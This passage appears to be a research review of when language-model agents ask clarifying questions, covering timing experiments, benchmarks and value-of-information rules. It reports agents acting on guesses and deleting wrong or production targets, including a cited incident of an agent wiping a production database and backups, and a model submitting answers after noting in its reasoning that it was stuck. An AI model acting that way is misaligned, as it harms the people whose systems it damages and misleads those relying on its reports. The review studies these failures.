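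Tulli et al. and Myers et al. asked people how they felt about questions from a robot or a simulated car. But their participants were there to interact with the robot or the car, so the questions didn't interrupt another activity.

Research on language-model agents has often modeled or simulated the person rather than studying real people. Wang and colleagues treat the costs of notifying someone and of getting their answer as known numbers. Gulati and colleagues measured how clarification affects the agent's work, but their simulated user had no other work to interrupt. To measure how interruptions affect people, an experiment could give them demanding work of their own while an agent carries out a task for them, then vary when and how often the agent asks questions. It would need to record the accuracy of the answers as well as time and stress, because someone who wants to get back to their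 own work may give the first answer that comes to mind.

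## Experiments that vary when a language-model agent is told what is missing

The timing of an answer matters to the agent's work as well as to the person's. This side is easier to measure, because a simulated user can supply the answer. Gulati and colleagues, a team at the consulting firm PwC, did this in the preprint of May 2026 that contains the quarterly report example. They start from a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

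VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of the missing information before work starts, and VOI(t) is its value if it arrives at time t. C(t) is the agent's commitment at time t, from 0 to 1. For example, if VOI(0) is 10 and C(t) is 0.5, VOI(t) is at most 5.

This is plausible if committed work is hard to redo. But suppose the report agent has built every table in calendar quarters and can regenerate them all in seconds. If commitment counts everything that depends on the missing information, C(t) is 1 and the bound implies that the answer is worthless, even though it would turn a wrong report into a right one. The bound therefore makes sense only if commitment excludes work the agent can easily redo.

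### Forced injection

Agents that ask early may differ in other ways from agents that ask late, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of timing. Gulati and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called forced injection. The agent starts an underspecified task and can't ask questions. At a point the experimenter chooses, it receives the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

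The 84 tasks come from LHAW, a benchmark that removes details from the instructions of existing tasks. Of these, 36 are from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use software tools, and 30 are from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work with websites, databases and files. The other 18 are programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas.

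Each model did each task under seven conditions: with full instructions, with some information missing throughout, and with that information arriving at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected run length. The expected run length is the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. If that average was ten actions, information due at 30% arrived at the third action. With three runs per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total.

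The measure of success is pass@3, the share of model-task pairs in which at least one of the three runs succeeded. It is usually higher than the share of individual runs that succeeded. If every run had an independent 40% chance of success, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
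| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On MCP-Atlas, giving agents missing information about the goal 10% of the way through a run helped almost as much as including it in the original instructions. At 30% it helped about a quarter as much, and at 70% it didn't help. Gulati and colleagues explain that these tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so choosing the wrong tools at the start wastes most of the run. In one example, the user wanted a CSV file, but agents chose JSON by default. When they were told the correct format halfway through, two of three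 models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

Information about inputs, such as where the data is, lost its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database until it finds them. This wastes some actions, but the agent also learns how the database is organized.

In the programming tasks, by contrast, learning the goal at 90% of the run still raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.71, about two thirds of the gain from full instructions. A likely reason is that agents can often adapt code they have already written. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference.

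The results for the other two kinds of information, constraints and context, are less useful. On MCP-Atlas, agents rarely met a missing constraint even when they knew it from the start (0.12). On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.81 when they learned a constraint at 10%, 0.68 when they learned it at 90%, and 0.56 when they never learned it. MCP-Atlas has only five cases of missing context. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better without the context (0.75) than with full instructions (0.67), presumably by chance.

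The percentages are also less precise than they look. MCP-Atlas runs lasted between 6 and 20 actions, so "10%" nearly always meant the first action. In a six-action run, the rounding rule put the 10% and 30% messages at the same action. The finding about goals therefore suggests that agents on short tasks need to know the goal within the first few actions, but it doesn't establish that an agent on a 200-action task can wait 20 actions before asking.

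### How much work a late answer wastes

Gulati and colleagues also counted how many of the actions an agent took before the message were absent from its run with full instructions. They treat this count as an upper limit on wasted work, since some of those actions may have been useful exploration.

| Benchmark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, share of actions | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
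| TheAgentCompany, share of actions | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, number of actions | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

On TheAgentCompany, the agent's first few actions were ones it needed to take anyway, such as opening a browser. Similarly, importing the monthly figures in the ten-step task did not commit the agent to anything.

But wasted work doesn't explain the results on MCP-Atlas. When the agent received missing goal information 30% of the way through the run instead of 10%, success fell from 0.78 to 0.50, while the wasted share of work rose by only about one percentage point. The waste figures combine all kinds of missing information, so the rise for goals alone may be steeper.

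Wasted actions are also a poor measure of commitment. The goal information was worth 0.40 at the start (0.80 − 0.40) and 0.38 at 10% of the run, so under the bound, commitment can't have been above 5% by then. But the wasted share was already 38%, so most of those early actions must have been easy to abandon.

Some results exceed the bound regardless of the commitment. Full information about inputs was worth 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, but 0.37 when it arrived 10% of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues attribute such reversals to small samples, and add that an agent may give more attention to a separate message than to a detail in a long set of instructions. If so, forced injection makes early answers look slightly better than the same information would be in complete instructions from the user.

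### Claims that go further than the data

The full results include 22 combinations of benchmark, missing information and late arrival time (70% or 90% of the way through the run). Success was lower than with never asking in six of them, the same in four and higher in 12, including all eight on SWE-Bench Pro. This differs from the abstract's claim that any clarification after the middle of the run leaves the agent worse off than never asking.

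The six low results are weak evidence of harm. The largest gap, 0.20, comes from a single case out of the five with missing context on MCP-Atlas. For missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, the result was 0.25 when the agent got the information 90% of the way through the run and 0.33 when it never got it, a difference of about two cases in 28. The results for missing goals, 0.39 and 0.40, are practically the same.

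The early drop for goals on MCP-Atlas is larger, from 14 successes in 18 cases when the information arrived 10% of the way through the run to nine at 30%. Even so, the claim that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% is too strong. Gulati and colleagues found that in tasks where the missing detail was critical to the outcome, information about goals or constraints could arrive as late as 30% of the way through and still help significantly. They found no such point for other tasks. Getting information about inputs or context was not significantly better than never getting it, no matter when it arrived, so the advice that questions about inputs can wait until the middle of a task has little support.

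The results also list more cases than should be possible. Thirty tasks and three models make 90 cases on TheAgentCompany, but the results list 130. For SWE-Bench Pro, they list 88 instead of at most 54. Tasks with several missing details are probably counted more than once, although according to a note they aren't. If so, the samples are smaller than they appear, and the results for different kinds of information overlap.

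The preprint is also inconsistent about whether earlier is better. Its abstract presents the findings as correcting the intuition that "earlier is always better", but its results section states that earlier is always better. The second statement fits the data better, since no row shows a convincing advantage for waiting.

Forced injection was unlikely to show such an advantage from waiting, because the message is always correct and places no burden on the user, so delaying it gains nothing. In the ten-step task, waiting could save the person a question. These experiments measure how a delay affects the work, which is only one part of deciding when to ask.

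Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the particular model. For each model, they ranked the tasks by how much clarification helped, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 across all three benchmarks. Agreement was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made no visible difference, so it may mostly reflect which tasks were impossible for every model.

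Wang and colleagues' own summary of the study is more cautious. They say the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and when the clarification arrives, and the data do support that.

### When the agents could choose

In a companion study, Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for asking the user questions and recorded 300 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. In the prompt, they told the agent that critical information might be missing and that it should ask for it.

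| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Questions in total | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 23 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 0 | not reported separately |

The prompt practically invited questions, so these models would probably ask even less in ordinary use. The models that asked rarely did so at the start. In sessions with a question, 72% of first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through the run.

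GPT-5.2 asked its questions 43% of the way through the run on average, which is inside the window that the body of the preprint gives for questions about inputs (roughly the first half), even though, according to the abstract, no current model asks within the best window. The windows also come mainly from MCP-Atlas, whereas these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where forced injection showed no reliable effect of timing on goals. It is still unknown whether these agents asked too late for their own tasks.

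Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as often as GPT-5.2 and succeeded in 11 sessions, compared with three for GPT-5.2. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, though they call this a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways. Their setup makes it doubtful, because the simulated user gave the missing details whatever the agent asked, so a vague question got the same reply as a precise one. They also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar figures for the first quarter.

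The difference between three and 11 successes could come entirely from how well each model does office work. Testing whether asking helped would require comparing sessions of the same model on the same task, with and without questions.

### Evidence from other experiments

No direct replication with newer models seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but several related experiments are relevant to the main claims. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete requests for 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map. In one condition, the agent received the missing detail 60% of the way through, measured against the length of a run with only the incomplete request. They compared each run with one in which the agent never received the detail.

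Across six models, the late detail turned 271 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gulati and colleagues also tested, the numbers were 55 and four. This is strong evidence against the claim that information after the middle of a run is worse than none. Most of the gain came within ten actions of the message, and some entire runs on MCP-Atlas are shorter than that. An agent may need that many actions to repair its work. These comparisons use a single arrival time, so they don't show how much better an earlier message would have been.

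Late information can still confuse a model. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) used a similar method on models partway through their reasoning, for example by changing the numbers in a math problem. Zou and colleagues describe its results as severe drops in performance. In a typical failure from their own tests, an agent acknowledged a new starting point for a route but then reported the travel time from the old one.

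Newer models don't always do best when they get everything at the start. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 30 web tasks, giving them either full instructions at the start or the same requirements in stages. Staged delivery improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left 40% unchanged. On average, agents met almost the same number of requirements either way, but they needed about six more actions per task when the requirements came in stages.

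On both sets of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol met more requirements with staged delivery, while Claude Opus 5.5 met fewer. This counts against the idea that timing effects depend mainly on the task.

Zhang and colleagues also object to timing messages by percentage. They recorded when each agent reached a task's first milestone, such as completing a search, as a percentage of the length of a run on the initial request. The average was 57%, but the earliest and latest agents on the same task were typically 36 percentage points apart. A message at 50% can therefore reach one agent before it has chosen an approach and another long afterwards. Gulati and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling the timing to each model's own runs, but that doesn't correct for agents taking the same steps in different orders.

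In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when they received them one after another, and every model did better the second way. But each new request also gave the agent another working session, and the extra sessions may account for the whole gain. When the user also reported failures, completion rose to 64.1%.

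In all of the experiments above, the agent did not choose when it received the information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents question a simulated client about 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. In one version, the agent had to ask all its questions before writing any code, while in the other it could alternate between asking and coding.

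| Projects that passed all tests | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

Both models did far better when they had to ask first. Shah and colleagues guarantee that the freedom to ask at any time can't hurt an agent whose policy is optimal, but these agents' policies evidently weren't optimal.

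Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse new answers with assumptions they have already built into the code. The agents may also have asked too little once they could postpone their questions. Both explanations fit the results of a separate test of how well the agents understood the requirements, in which they scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower when they could ask during coding. A designer who can't rely on an agent to ask at the right time has good reason to make it ask before it starts projects like these, where much of what the client wants isn't in the files.

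## How often language-model agents ask, and methods for deciding when they should

In the 300-session study, one model asked a question in about half of its sessions and another never asked. These rates are hard to interpret on their own, because an agent that rarely asks may be guessing or may have found the information itself. Several benchmarks therefore remove specific information, so researchers know what each agent needed to ask about.

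### How much performance questions recover

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, start with tasks that agents can do at least partly with full instructions. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and scores each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: how badly the task would go without it (criticality), and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The two scores give a priority for removal:

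priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential file name that an agent might guess from the folder would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The program then deletes one or two pieces. It can also replace a piece with a vague phrase such as "the file". This can be harder for agents because they may notice a missing piece but often assume they know which file the phrase means.

Because the scores are only predictions, Pu and colleagues ran agents on every variant. They discarded variants that had become a different but complete task, for example when "find users aged 18 to 34" became "find all users". Of the final 285 variants, agents always failed without the missing information in 121, had mixed results in 94, and reliably worked it out in 70.

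Agents attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table covers 100 variants from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded. The question totals are approximate.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained per question |
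|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 207 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 162 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 484 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 139 | 0.15 |

The first three models score 100% with full instructions because Pu and colleagues selected tasks that those models could do. By asking questions, each model recovered between 43% and 67% of what it had lost. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked 2.6 times as many questions.

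Gain per question is useful for detecting wasteful questions but is a poor way to rank agents, because an agent can score well by asking very little. On office tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 48% of runs and gained 7.1 points, with a gain per question of 0.08.

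A better measure is how much additional questions contribute. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was waiting in a live session to help. This time they measured the average share of each task that the agent completed.

| Prompt | Questions | Gain in share of task completed |
|---|---|---|
| User is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Original prompt | 186 | 23.3 points |
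| User is waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11 each, and the last 80 only 0.03 each. The figures come from separate sets of runs, so the differences are noisy, but they suggest that the warning about a busy user made the agent drop questions nearly as useful as the ones it kept, while the invitation to ask freely mostly added questions of little use.

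An agent's query rate also varies with the type of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on office tasks but only 11% of runs on programming tasks, where being able to ask didn't raise its success rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of the programming runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

### Penalizing needless and missed questions

*LHAW* reports success and the number of questions separately. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) combines needless and missed questions in one score. Half of its 300 tasks are programming and half are database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent can't look up or reliably guess. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but "quick" isn't defined.

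A simulated person resolves a blocker only if the agent's question targets it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

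| Model and task type | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
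| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The collapse in success is partly due to the design, which requires an agent to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others. It will resolve all four in about 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on about 36% of tasks. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% on databases, so a fairly good rate of asking can still produce a very low success rate.

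Ask-F1 also weighs needless questions against unresolved blockers in a way many users wouldn't accept. On a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves three and asks nothing else scores 86%, while an agent that resolves all four but asks two needless questions scores 80%. Only the second agent can do the task, yet it scores lower. Someone waiting for an important report would probably rather answer the two extra questions.

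Agents find many blockers only once they start looking around. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask about the database tasks without access to the databases or their documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In SWE-Clar, however, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did much better when it had to ask all its questions before coding. Reading files doesn't commit an agent to anything, so a rule that lets it read freely but makes it ask before changing anything would fit both results.

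Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures to follow what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found many blockers but asked broad questions, which lowered its precision. These failures need different remedies, since a model that already detects that it is stuck doesn't need to get better at detecting gaps.

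Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambig-SWE* that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When instructions were incomplete, interacting with the user improved the models' performance by up to 74% compared with not interacting.

### Acting on a guess

Guessing is most dangerous when an agent works on live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted a company's production database and its backups. To study such mistakes safely, they wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions, making 2,208 requests in all. The versions differ in how clearly the user states the action, how clearly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would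 affect shared or production systems.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. They turned off permission requests, so nothing stopped an agent from acting.

| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Wrong target or too broad an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 38% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 45% | 27% |
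| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 11% | 32% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32% | 33% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 2% | 46% |

Of all runs, including those where the request was perfectly clear, 27% to 46% went wrong in this way. The figures in the paper's abstract are higher, at 55.8% to 67.8%, because they are percentages of only the runs in which the agent acted.

The results for the vaguest targets are the best measure of guessing. When a request such as "delete the old one" could refer to several objects, agents still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination. About three quarters of those actions affected a wrong target, compared with about 10% when the target was uniquely named.

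Agents hardly took the stakes into account. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread or be irreversible. An agent that followed the VOI rule would ask much more often in the second case.

Agents asked more often as the target grew vaguer, but not always as the intended action did. The share of Claude Code runs with a question rose to 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness about the action, then fell to 50% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ask about a missing target by listing the candidates, whereas a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about. Even then, the agent could propose an interpretation and ask whether it is right.

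Requiring permission for every action isn't a good substitute for asking clarifying questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. A user who is used to approving everything may approve deleting the wrong branch, but would have to choose if the agent listed three branches and asked which one to delete.

### Why a question can make an answer worse

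These benchmarks mostly concern information without which the task fails. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, study preferences about how to explain something, such as how much technical language to use. They gave 21 models questions from ten existing tests, along with simulated users whose preferences varied with the question. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full preferences. A language model graded how well each answer fitted the user, and Li and colleagues placed the result on a common scale:

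score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic answer) / (fit with full preferences − fit of generic answer)

A negative score means the answer fitted the user worse after the model had asked questions. This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%. Later papers describe this as 29% of attempts to elicit preferences, but each combination averages many conversations, so the figure is not the share of individual attempts. Some of the 61 scores are only just below zero, such as −0.1, and could be due to chance.

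In theory, asking a question shouldn't lower the expected quality of a system's response, leaving aside the burden on the user, because a system that updates its beliefs correctly can always ignore the user's answer. When asking does lower quality, the problem must be in how the model uses the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that models overcorrect. If a user says they like simple language, for example, the model might remove technical detail the user also wanted. On average, models asked only about 1.5 of the five questions they were allowed, so they often had an answer about only one preference and had to guess the others.

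Adapting to a user can also disrupt a model's reasoning. Average accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when models knew the user's preferences from the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the drop therefore occurred even when models asked no questions. Accuracy fell most in mathematics, where a model that has to avoid calculus, for example, may not find another correct method.

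Models that asked more questions tended to produce answers that fit users' preferences better, but forcing them to ask more didn't always help. When Li and colleagues made models ask two, four or eight questions, additional questions improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science. The models may have asked about the wrong things or been unable to satisfy several preferences at once. Controlling only the number of questions won't fix either problem.

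The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because only the prompt for the asking condition includes an instruction to personalize the answer. A better control would include that instruction without letting the model ask. Researchers could then measure how much of the drop in fit comes from the instruction and how much from the user's replies.

### Choosing questions for a new user

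A system with no history of a user can still learn from other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Pep for four of the *PrefDisco* tests. Each task has 20 to 30 possible preferences, of which a typical user cares about two to four.

1. Before meeting the user, it learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to occur together.
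2. It starts with the average preferences and an estimate of how uncertain each one is.
3. It asks about the preference whose answer would tell it most about the user's profile as a whole. On some tests, it instead asks about the preference it is least sure of.
4. It updates its beliefs about all preferences, including those it hasn't asked about, and chooses the next question.
5. After five questions, it gives the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the answer.

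In one example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, Pep next asks about formal definitions, because that user probably wants a formal explanation. If the user likes a conversational tone, Pep asks about humor.

Bose and colleagues compared Pep with four alternatives. The first was a language model prompted to ask good questions. The second was CollabLLM, a model trained to do well over whole conversations. The third was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final answer, and the fourth used average preferences and asked no questions. The scores use the same scale as *PrefDisco*.

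| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| CollabLLM | 20 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Pep, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Pep averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning, the comparison the paper emphasizes, and 75.5 for a method that asks nothing and relies on average preferences. The method that asks nothing also beats reinforcement learning on three of the four tests. Pep's five questions therefore add only about five points over average preferences, or one point per question. Because Pep always asks five questions, it selects what to ask but does not determine whether asking is worthwhile. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question.

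When the average gain is five points, some users may still benefit much more. Bose and colleagues give the example of two people who ask what to take for a headache. One is a runner who wants fast relief, and the other is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen. The second person may not know that her pregnancy matters, so she may not mention it. A medical assistant should ask about pregnancy even if the answer rarely changes its recommendation.

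The reinforcement-learning agent did poorly because it received one reward after five questions, with little to indicate which question had helped. On the mathematics test, it asked every user the same questions whatever they answered. Pep avoids this by learning from each preference in the profiles separately. However, the profiles belong to simulated users, and a language model may combine preferences in more regular patterns than real people do.

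### Estimating what an answer is worth

Dong and colleagues' method does include a rule for when to stop. It needs no training and can use an existing language model. At each turn, the agent does the following:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and estimates what the user would probably want after hearing it.
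4. The agent calculates the VOI of each question from these estimates and subtracts a fixed cost, c.
5. If the best result is positive, the agent asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts. A limit on the number of questions also applies.

Dong and colleagues compared this rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. The VOI rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. In a game that mixed guesses about animals with medical diagnoses, the VOI rule scored 14.14 at a cost of 0.01 per question, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

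A single confidence threshold does badly here because a correct diagnosis earns 10 points and correctly guessing the animal earns only 1. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in each guess and each question deducts 0.2 points. A perfect answer would raise the expected score by 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the diagnosis, so the agent should guess the animal but ask about the diagnosis.

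The rule is myopic, so it can miss a useful series of questions, as in Boutilier's ring example. It also depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is wrongly certain will calculate that no answer could change its decision. Wrong certainty is the GPT models' typical failure in *HiL-Bench*, so the rule might not help where agents most need to ask. The calculation also takes time. With five candidate questions and three possible answers to each, the model has to recalculate its probabilities 15 times before each decision.

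This approach has a longer history in research on clarifying questions. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank questions about a written post p by their expected value:

EVPI(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. The sum is over the possible answers a, and U measures how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. Because the formula doesn't subtract the value of proceeding without an answer or the cost of asking, it can be used to choose the best question but not to decide whether to ask it.

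According to Wang and colleagues, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the parameters of software tools. They separate uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Suppose a flight-booking tool needs a date and a cabin class. The user said "Friday", which is equally likely to mean either of two dates, and the agent is 95% sure they want economy class. If a wrong date loses 10 points and a wrong class loses 4, a perfect answer saves an average of 5 points for the date and 0.2 for the class. If asking loses 1 point, the agent should ask only about the date. If it is also unsure which date format the tool requires, it should read the tool's documentation, since the user can't be expected to know.

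Another method has tool-using agents ask a question after a tool call fails because information is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures the quality of a question by how far the answer shifts the model's belief toward the user's true goal. A failed call is a convenient signal that the agent needs help, but many wrong guesses produce no error. The quarterly report agent, for example, could wrongly build every table in calendar quarters without any tool call failing.

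Information gain and VOI are closely related, although their recommendations differ. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their rule reduces to information gain when asking has no cost, the agent learns nothing from acting, and its only reward is for reducing uncertainty. A designer who uses information gain to decide when to ask in effect makes all three assumptions.

### Training agents to ask

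Developers often train models on people's ratings of single replies, which can discourage questions. Suppose raters score the report agent's next message from 0 to 10. A finished report in calendar quarters has a 0.7 probability of being right, so it scores 7 on average, or more if some raters don't notice when the quarters are wrong. A question might score 4 because it doesn't deliver a report. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to guess. If raters instead waited for the finished work, asking would score 9, which is 10 for the right report minus 1 for the interruption.

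Rewards for completing tasks can have a similar effect. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that stops to ask earns no reward, while one that guesses will sometimes be right. Ji and colleagues argue that such rewards select for acting, and that training should instead reward agents for asking when a target is unclear and acting when it is clear.

CollabLLM (2025) addresses the problem with single ratings by simulating later turns of the conversation and rewarding replies that lead to good results. The model has no explicit threshold for asking, but learns to ask where conversations with a question tend to end better. In Bose and colleagues' tests, CollabLLM did little to uncover users' preferences. It often changed its next question in response to an answer, but kept to general topics such as the user's background. Its developers trained it for conversation in general, so these tests didn't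 cover its main purpose.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 tasks and rewarded its questions directly. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On 30 new database tasks and 30 new programming tasks, the trained model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on either type also improved results on the other, which suggests that the model learned something more general than when to ask in one type of task.

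These rewards implicitly set how much the agent should bother people. With four blockers, a useful question adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a useless one subtracts 0.1. If p is the chance that a question is useful, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. The agent should therefore ask even if it expects five out of six questions to be useless. That may be reasonable when a question could prevent a serious database error, but few people would want it for the layout of a report.

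A designer can also encourage questions without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues describe a system by Edwards and Schuster (2026) in which one agent checks the instructions for gaps and another writes the code. The checking agent has no code to finish, so this separation might help a model that notices a gap but carries on without asking. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in the OpenCode harness, and they suspect this is because Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking the user.

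### What simulated users leave untested

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, who answer immediately, don't get tired and usually know exactly what they want. The busy executive in *LHAW* was only a sentence in the prompt, so the experiment measured how an agent responds to being told that someone is busy, not whether it correctly judged the value of that person's time.

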